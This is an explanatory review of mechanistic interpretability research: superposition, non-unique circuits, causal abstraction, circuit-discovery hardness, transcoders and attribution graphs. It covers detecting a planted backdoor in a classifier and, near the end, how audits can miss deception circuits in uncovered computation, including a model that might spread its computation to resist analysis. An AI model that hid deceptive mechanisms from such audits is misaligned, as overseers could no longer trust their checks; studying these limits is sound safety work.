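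*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) states, however, that no equivalent array exists for a layer with a nonlinear activation such as swish. The weight matrices of a SwiGLU layer can still be stacked into a three-dimensional block, but the block no longer describes what the layer computes. Nearly all deployed models use gated layers with such an activation, so anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch. *CP-MLPs* (2026) puts bilinear, SwiGLU and several other layers into a common notation, which makes them easier to compare but does not remove swish. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) works with existing models by calculating a polynomial that approximates each ordinary MLP. Its quadratic approximations have the same kind of eigenvectors as a bilinear layer, but how well these describe the model depends on how close the approximation is.

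Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, also remove the softmax. Their attention layers compute two sets of raw scores and multiply them, which makes each layer a polynomial of degree five in its input. Each set of scores contributes two degrees, and the values contribute one. A whole transformer built this way is a polynomial whose coefficients are determined directly by the weights, and the reservations about frozen attention patterns do not apply to it.

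They used this to compare networks without running them on any data. In one test, they trained a bilinear image classifier on house numbers, then planted a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10 per cent of the training images and labelling those images "9". Comparisons based on clean images missed the change because the network behaved normally on them. The weight-based comparison detected it and traced it to the output for 9.

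The full expansion is exact but still long, because degrees multiply from layer to layer. Two of these attention layers in a row already give a polynomial of degree 25. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid writing it out by processing one layer at a time, which is enough for measuring how similar two models are. Reading the individual terms is harder, and a commenter on the post about tensor transformers notes that the number of polynomial terms grows exponentially there too. The largest language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested had two layers.

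## What theory proves about the limits of reverse-engineering

Explaining a network requires deciding which parts of its computation to name and showing that the names are accurate, so a polynomial that reproduces the network exactly does not by itself explain it. Several formal results concern how far such explanation is possible, even for an examiner who has every weight and activation. Each result rests on assumptions, and it is often unclear how well these describe the networks that companies train.

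### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out the superposition hypothesis, which relies on the fact that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in n-dimensional space grows exponentially with n, even though at most n directions can be mutually perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that for any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there are at least e^(cε²n) unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are at most ε in absolute value, where c is a constant.

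Picking directions at random proves that a wide model can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Two random unit vectors in n dimensions usually have a dot product near zero, and the chance that its size exceeds ε is at most about 2e^(−ε²n/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs. So if N is no more than e^(ε²n/4), the expected number of pairs whose dot product exceeds ε in size is below one, and some choice of vectors must have no such pairs. With ε = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192. In 768 dimensions it guarantees only six, far fewer than the 768 exactly perpendicular directions that fit there, so the argument is informative only for wide models.

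The overlap causes interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through one way to fit three features into a plane, using unit vectors at 120° to one another, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. To read a colour back, a decoder takes the dot product of the stored vector with that colour's direction and sets negative results to zero.

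| Colours present | Raw readings (red, green, blue) | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single colour exactly, and two colours at half strength each. All three together cancel out, leaving the same vector as no colour at all, so no decoder could tell those two cases apart. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, where only a few are active at once.

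Rearranging the vectors cannot remove the overlap when there are more vectors than dimensions. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared dot products, summed over all ordered pairs of different vectors, total at least d(d − m)/m. The proof uses the matrix of all dot products, which has at most m nonzero eigenvalues. These add up to d, so their squares add up to at least d²/m. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, and subtracting the d ones on the diagonal gives the bound. For three colours in a plane, the bound is 1.5, which the 120° arrangement attains.

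This limits the geometry, but a nonlinear decoder can still read sparse features well. Shi and colleagues give an example in which one dimension stores two features as f₁ − f₂, and each feature is active with probability p. A decoder that uses the sign fails only when both are active. At p = 0.01, it recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers at most 50 per cent. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the network has stored and can recover.

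If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, which means that they respond to several features. But neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't outnumber them. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular features by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features remain perpendicular. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which training put several features on one neuron even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In either case, labelling neurons one at a time fails.

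Computing new features takes more width than storing them. The same survey covers a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that output d′ logical ANDs of pairs of inputs, in an order set by the weights. There are d′! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(d′!) bits, or about 18.5 million bits for a million outputs. A layer of width m has m² weights, so with fixed depth and precision the width must grow at least as fast as √(d′ log d′), while storing the outputs needs a width that grows only as log d′. The bound applies to architectures that must be able to implement every ordering, and one specialised function may need much less width.

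In a related result, Hänni and colleagues show that a linear map can read the AND of every pair of inputs from suitable random one-layer networks. A probe can therefore find a seemingly computed feature in a network that never learned to compute anything.

It is less clear whether training finds such compressed schemes. Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues found that this advantage came from a linear term added to the training target and vanished when they removed that term. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the network without the term. Under squared error it handled only half the features, but under fourth-power error, which penalises large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons.

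### Two explanations of one network

Even without superposition, a network can have more than one correct explanation. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(a − b), h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

It adds them up as s = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ and answers yes if s is above 0.5.

| a, b | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
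| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The network detects whether exactly one input is on. One explanation is that it counts the active inputs with h₁ and uses h₂ to cancel the count when both are on. Deleting h₃ and h₄ leaves every answer unchanged, which supports this explanation. Another explanation is that h₃ detects a without b and h₄ detects b without a, and deleting h₁ and h₂ also leaves every answer unchanged. The two circuits share no neurons, and each breaks if it loses either of its neurons. One can also describe the circuit of h₃ and h₄ as either a pair of detectors or the absolute value of a − b.

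Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in small networks trained on toy tasks, where they could enumerate every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that they found multiple circuits with zero error, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that fit the same network, and that the numbers grew dramatically with model size. This refutes the assumption that the field's usual criteria pick out one explanation, although it is evidence from enumeration and not a theorem about all networks.

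Later work on larger models has had mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that non-uniqueness persists in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that the structurally different circuits implemented identical functions, which would make the problem fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible analytic choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

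Whether it is acceptable to have several valid explanations depends on what they are for. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) take the pragmatic view that a circuit should be a short description that helps people predict or control a model. Either account of the four-neuron network is enough to predict its behaviour, but one is not enough to control it, because the behaviour remains after someone deletes h₁ and h₂. This also happens in real models. When Wang and colleagues removed the primary attention heads they had found in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. So an auditor who wants to rule out a behaviour has to find every circuit that can produce it.

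### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. It treats the algorithm as a small causal model, a set of variables each computed from earlier ones. It then checks whether the network and the algorithm respond the same way when someone swaps an internal state from one run into another.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a capable model completes with "Juana". Their algorithm uses a single internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person's name.

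1. Run the network on this base prompt and on a source prompt in which the first person named does the giving. Save the hidden states h_b and h_s at a chosen layer.
2. Apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a hidden state in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for the algorithm's variable.
3. Replace those coordinates of φ(h_b) with the ones from φ(h_s), convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish.
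4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, which now takes Juana to be the giver and outputs "Kristi". The network passes if it also outputs "Kristi".

The share of swaps on which the two agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Researchers train φ to maximize this accuracy. They have mostly limited φ to rotations because they assume that networks store information along straight directions.

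Sutter and colleagues proved that the test is empty without some such limit. For any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, there is an alignment map with perfect accuracy:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
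- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because each hidden state belongs to a single input, φ can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, calculates the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and puts that value in one coordinate. The remaining coordinates keep the information that later layers need. Some swaps produce combinations that no real input would, and φ⁻¹ sends each of these to a hidden state that gives the output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists. Since φ itself computes the algorithm, we can't learn anything about the network from a perfect score.

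The conditions are fairly mild. The researchers also proved that the second condition holds almost surely for randomly initialised transformers, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

A smaller example shows how a change of coordinates can change the explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit with four binary inputs. It checks whether the first two are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree. An invertible relabelling turns it into a circuit that still makes the first check but computes the output from all four inputs without using that check's result. Each description can be translated into the other, but the first check affects the output only in the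 original.

The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn one from data. Sutter and colleagues found that they often could. Their nonlinear maps scored above 80 per cent on a small untrained network and near 100 per cent on untrained Pythia models, which cannot do the name task at all. With the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own performance did.

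This last result supports allowing only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this restriction but say that they cannot justify the intuition formally. But growing evidence suggests that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear test would miss. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging an explanation instead by whether it generalises and predicts. Sutter and colleagues' results also give this standard some support, because the accuracy of their learned map fell sharply when the names in the test set differed from those in the training set.

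Neither reply fully restores the test. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that linear maps, and even plain rotations, can produce spurious matches. Suppose a model has a coordinate n that controls the verb, where negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". If we add a neuron g that records the subject's gender (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman") and connect its output to nothing, the model behaves exactly as before. The map can then use the direction halfway between g and n.

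If the base sentence is about a man (g = −1, n = −0.5) and the source sentence is about a woman (g = 1, n = −0.5), swapping the coordinate along the halfway direction adds 1 to both g and n. The new n is 0.5, so the model writes "are", and the test wrongly indicates that gender controls the verb. Testing new sentences would not expose the error, because the extra neuron records gender in those too. Deleting that neuron would expose it, because the model's output would stay the same.

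*Parasite Features* reports such matches in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Passing the swap test is thus necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The test is also all-or-nothing, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, which makes it awkward to apply to the partial explanations researchers usually have.

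### The cost of finding the right circuit

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as the right circuit, finding it could take too long. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten, too many to check one by one. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether any method could avoid such a search. They studied multi-layer perceptrons and defined a circuit as a subset of the neurons. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the network's output with everything else removed.

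| What the analyst asks for | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential to it | Solvable in polynomial time | Open |

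A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for a large family of famous problems. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. The proofs turn each instance of a problem already known to be hard into a network that contains a suitable circuit exactly when the instance has a solution.

Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder still. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it on one input, but checking it on all inputs is itself a huge search. This puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, thought to lie beyond NP. The problem stays hard even if the network has only a few layers. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest doesn't remove the difficulty either, since Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast methods that guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum.

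The easy case in the last row corresponds to what existing tools do. One can find a circuit by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one deleted. In the four-neuron network with input a = 1, b = 0, deleting h₁, h₂ and h₃ in that order changes the answer at h₃, which leaves the circuit {h₃, h₄}. Starting from h₄ and working back, the answer changes only at h₁, which leaves {h₁}. That circuit gives the right answer for this input but the wrong one when both inputs are on. Conmy and colleagues' widely used automated method also removes components one by one when the effect is small. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why such tools find circuits that include unnecessary parts, vary with the settings and fail outside the data used to find them.

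These are worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs are built to be difficult. Trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also point out that the single-input, NP-complete versions can be translated into logic problems for which good solvers exist, and that checking whether a behaviour survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen set is manageable if the set is small. Their results apply to transformers only for searches over neurons in the MLP layers.

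*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which imply that any such method must guarantee something weaker than the smallest circuit, cover only some networks or inputs, or take impractically long on some searches.

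## How much of a transformer's computation has been explained

The hardness theorems concern worst cases, so only attempts on trained models can show how much of a model can be reverse-engineered in practice. Early attempts traced circuits by hand, one attention head at a time. Most current attempts train a second, more readable network to replace part of the original. This covers much more of the model, but the readable network may not compute its outputs the same way as the part it replaces.

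### Testing a circuit by removing parts of the model

To find out whether an attention head matters for a behaviour, a researcher can remove it and rerun the model. The simplest way is to set the head's output to zero, but later layers may depend on its usual output, so zeroing it can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some reference texts, which removes only the information that varies between those texts. Activation patching replaces the output with the head's output from a run on a different input. Path patching changes only the head's contribution to the input of one chosen component.

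Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3 per cent of the time. Their reference texts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so an ablated head still carried grammatical information but nothing about which name repeats.

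Working backwards from the output, they arrived at a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last token, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

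Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit against three criteria. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | A gap of 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87 per cent of the effect |
| Completeness | The circuit and the model stay close when both lose the same set of heads, whatever the set | Small gaps for random sets, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a deliberate search |
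| Minimality | Each head makes a difference once some others are gone | Every head passes, some with an effect of only about 1 per cent |

The completeness test is needed because models have redundant parts. In the four-neuron network described earlier, an explanation that includes only one of the two circuits passes a faithfulness test, but if that circuit is deleted, the network still works while the explanation has nothing left in it. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy because of its backup heads. When the researchers ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. The gap of 3.09 is nearly as large as the whole effect, so the 26 heads leave out something important.

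Measuring only faithfulness would have favoured a worse explanation. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer's score, performed within 0.1 of the full model. But when the researchers tested completeness by removing random sets of heads, the simpler circuit was clearly less complete.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also did not analyse the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task with only the first of them.

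Automated searches are faster, but some of the circuits they find are poor. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for circuits that a method called EAP found for the same GPT-2 behaviour. Across variants of the task, the scores ranged from −0.85 to 0.42, where 1 conventionally means that the circuit fully matches the model. The lowest score came from a circuit both found and tested on sentences with three people.

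### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Attention heads are large units, and many MLP neurons are polysemantic. Researchers therefore try to recover the features that a model stores in superposition. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, which turns an activation x into a list of features f and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f

The list f is much longer than x, but training pushes nearly all of f's entries to zero. In the original version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activating many features. A common alternative drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. After training, a researcher or another language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

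A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model without showing how the MLP transforms them. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this to trace circuits through MLP layers in a way that does not depend on a particular input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of layer l is

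ŷₗ = Σₖ Wₖₗ fₖ

summed over all layers k up to l. A concept that the original model passes along through five layers can then appear as one feature instead of five.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure that uses cross-layer transcoders to explain a model's response to a single prompt. Anthropic researchers used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku for the Dallas example described earlier.

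1. Train a cross-layer transcoder on the model's activations. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token.
2. Substitute it for all the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed. At each layer and token, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as an "error node".
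4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the first node's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second. Since attention is now fixed, a feature's input is simply the sum of its incoming edges.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most affect the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
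6. Group similar features by hand, label the groups, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features for saying that word's first letter and then to features for saying "DAG". The graph does not show why attention heads moved information from those words, because step 3 takes the attention patterns as given. Kamath and colleagues later added that explanation, with the limits described earlier.

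### Coverage figures

After step 3, the corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly because the error nodes supply whatever is missing, so the match is not evidence of understanding. A fairer test is to run the replacement model without corrections. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. They excluded the easiest cases by keeping only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

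Two softer scores measure how much of a graph's influence passes through features instead of error nodes. Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from one feature, that feature gets 70 per cent of its own input from the prompt's tokens, and error nodes supply the rest in both cases. The completeness score averages, over nodes, the share of input that doesn't come from error nodes, so here it lies between 0.7 and 0.8. (Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion is a different test.) The replacement score counts only paths from the tokens to the output that avoid error nodes entirely, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

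*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers. Transcoders usually have either a fixed number of active features per layer or a penalty that controls the number only indirectly. The paper's transcoder has a fixed total of 360 active features per token and learns during training how to divide them between layers. On 100 prompts, it reached a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.589 for the usual penalty method, which used more features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for this kind of work, reports higher scores on two much smaller models.

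| Work | Model | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 11.5% | 0.61 (one prompt) | 0.80 (one prompt) |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% | No average given | No average given |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 20–30% | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

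These groups used different prompts and dictionary sizes, so the table cannot establish a trend with model size. In the table's 8-billion-parameter model, well over a third of the influence on an answer still passes through parts of the computation that nobody can interpret. The errors are largest in the middle of the network, where nearly 40 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs remains unexplained in layers 15 to 19 of Qwen3-8B-Base.

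Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features in a dictionary reduces the unexplained variance by about 11 per cent of its current value. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

Even the 0.617 overstates what people understand. It takes attention patterns as given, and it counts a path as explained if it runs through features, whether or not anyone has labelled those features correctly. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels on addition, where they could plot each feature's activity over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had first labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for any sum that ends in 5. Features for refusals or deception can't be checked on a grid like this, so their labels are probably less reliable.

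Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from one prompt in four. This is the most practical figure but also the least precise, because it rests on their own judgement. Even for those prompts, they say their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### What it costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end data-centre processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training text, they estimate about 3,844 hours. The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but its transcoder would take about 18 times as long to train. *CLT-Forge* trained one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor-hours.

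Compute requirements are falling as methods improve. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster by processing only the active features, though they say that limited compute still kept them from studying larger models. A developer needs to do the training only once per model and can then trace as many prompts as it likes, but people have to read the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture for a prompt is usually clear within one or two hours, but confirming it by experiment takes more time.

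### Features that depend on the random seed

The features in a dictionary depend on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds.

Feature instability may matter less for prediction than it seems to. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features differ individually from run to run but concentrate in subspaces that recur. An analyst can therefore rely on those subspaces, but a label attached to a single unstable feature may mean nothing in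 the next run.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) suggest in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many of the features that recur across training seeds are copies of individual neurons. They trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In the largest pair, with about a million features per transcoder, only 22,000 features had a close match under the other seed. That is slightly more than the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. Roughly half of the 22,000 closely matched a single neuron, and the share was higher in smaller transcoders.

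They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, with the original MLP's. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 means that the two matrices point the same way. The features that copied neurons reached this score by themselves, and all the other features together reached about 0.05. So most of the dictionary helped reconstruct the MLP's outputs without matching how the MLP responds to small changes in its inputs.

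Researchers may not always need a dictionary if neurons account for so much of the computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits built from neuron activations are about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, which closes much of the gap with sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons performed clearly worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result, then found that adding one trained linear map to the most active neurons brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's than using a transcoder did. Transcoders still have some advantages, such as features for particular two-word phrases, which neurons in ordinary models almost never single out.

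### Splitting, absorption and imitation by other means

A dictionary's features can also fail to match the concepts researchers want to track. In feature splitting, a general concept breaks up into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, so an apparent "US cities" feature is inactive for New York and Los Angeles. An auditor who watches only the general feature would miss those cases. Larger dictionaries reduce reconstruction error but make features narrower, which makes splitting worse.

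A harder problem is that a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs by a different computation. A toy example in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, uses a layer that computes the absolute value of each number x with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If one list of numbers appears often in the training data, a transcoder can reserve a single feature for that list and output the stored answer. Training for sparsity favours this solution because it uses fewer active features than calculating each absolute value. The outputs are right, but an analyst reading the transcoder would find a memorised answer where the original model has a general rule.

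Cross-layer transcoders can also reproduce a network's behaviour while misrepresenting the steps that produce it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a small logical network whose workings were known. The transcoder replaced a computation of several successive steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties favoured this replacement. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar in a prompt about Copenhagen. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain.

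Interventions on the original model are the main protection against such errors. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features and compared the effects with what their graphs predicted. The predicted and measured rankings of features' effects on one another matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged substantially over further layers. They usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the layer where the effect was largest. These results are good evidence for a broad claim, such as that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step in producing the answer Austin, but weak evidence for the details of a graph.

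### Networks trained on group operations

Incomplete explanations are unsurprising for commercial models, which are very large, but small networks trained on a single mathematical task have also been hard to explain. Barez and colleagues describe the case of networks trained on group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set, such as the numbers 0 to 5 with addition that wraps around after 5.

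Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained these networks using representation theory, which describes group elements as matrices, so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. For example, each number from 0 to 5 can be represented as a rotation by that many sixths of a turn. Adding 4 and 1 means rotating by 240° and then by 60°, which gives 300°, the rotation for 5. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this account was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that make up a group, such as the even and odd numbers here. Because 4 is even and 1 is odd, their sum is odd. Both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so their sum leaves a remainder of 2, and 5 is the only number from 0 to 5 that meets both conditions.

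Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that both analyses were incomplete and gave a broader framework that covers them. All three teams had studied tiny networks in detail, on a task whose mathematics is fully understood, yet the first two missed part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues take this to mean that a mechanistic finding is the best explanation of the current evidence and remains open to revision. The method also worked as science should, because each revision explained more than the last.

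### From "no deception circuit was found" to "none exists"

Safety claims often depend on showing that something is absent from a model, and incomplete explanations are weakest as evidence for such claims. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit, although one could be in the other 70 per cent.

Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has such a circuit, and that a search would find it 30 per cent of the time if it were there. After an unsuccessful search, the suspicion should fall to 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7 per cent. If the search would find the circuit 90 per cent of the time, the suspicion should fall to about 1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say of their own method that a failure to find problems would justify only a very modest reduction in concern.

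Real searches are probably worse than this calculation assumes, because the unexplained part of a model is not a random sample. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Dictionaries learn from typical text and do badly on the strange inputs for which an auditor most needs them. Graphs also show only active features by default, so they miss cases where the important event was switching a feature off.

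Choosing which features to inspect by their labels also risks missing some that matter. In a second hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a safety team checks the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds that none of them causes deception. Features with harmless-sounding labels could still contribute to it. If the team studied a replacement model, the original could also contain a mechanism that the replacement lacks.

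Deleting a known circuit leaves the same uncertainty, as the backup heads in GPT-2 show. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model might learn to spread out its computation in ways that resist analysis, though they don't claim that anyone has observed this.

They propose stating exactly what the search covered, for example that no deception circuit appeared among the nodes and edges in the top 10 per cent by attribution score. They also want behavioural and adversarial tests alongside it. A positive finding needs much less coverage. If researchers find a deceptive mechanism and confirm it by intervening on the original model, the finding holds even if most of the model remains unexplained.

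### Complete explanations or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what interpretability is for, and therefore about how much this incompleteness matters. Barez and colleagues use the term "ambitious interpretability" for work that aims at a full mechanistic understanding of a model. Pragmatic interpretability is the search for methods that help with a particular safety task now, even if no one understands the whole mechanism.

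Ameisen and colleagues' ambitious goal is a description built from units that people can interpret, joined by connections that hold for every input. They say their own graphs fall short because each holds for only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the remaining gaps are "unacceptably large" for anyone who wants to guarantee that powerful AI systems are aligned and controllable. Both groups expect better tools to replace their current ones.

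Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, warn of a "complete understanding" trap, in which developers wait for a level of transparency that may be impractical. They think partial understanding combined with strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for general AI services, with exceptions for special cases such as high-stakes domains. They add that delay deprives people of benefits and developers of lessons from real use. Paulo and Belrose take a similarly modest view of sparse autoencoders, which they see as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features a model actually uses.

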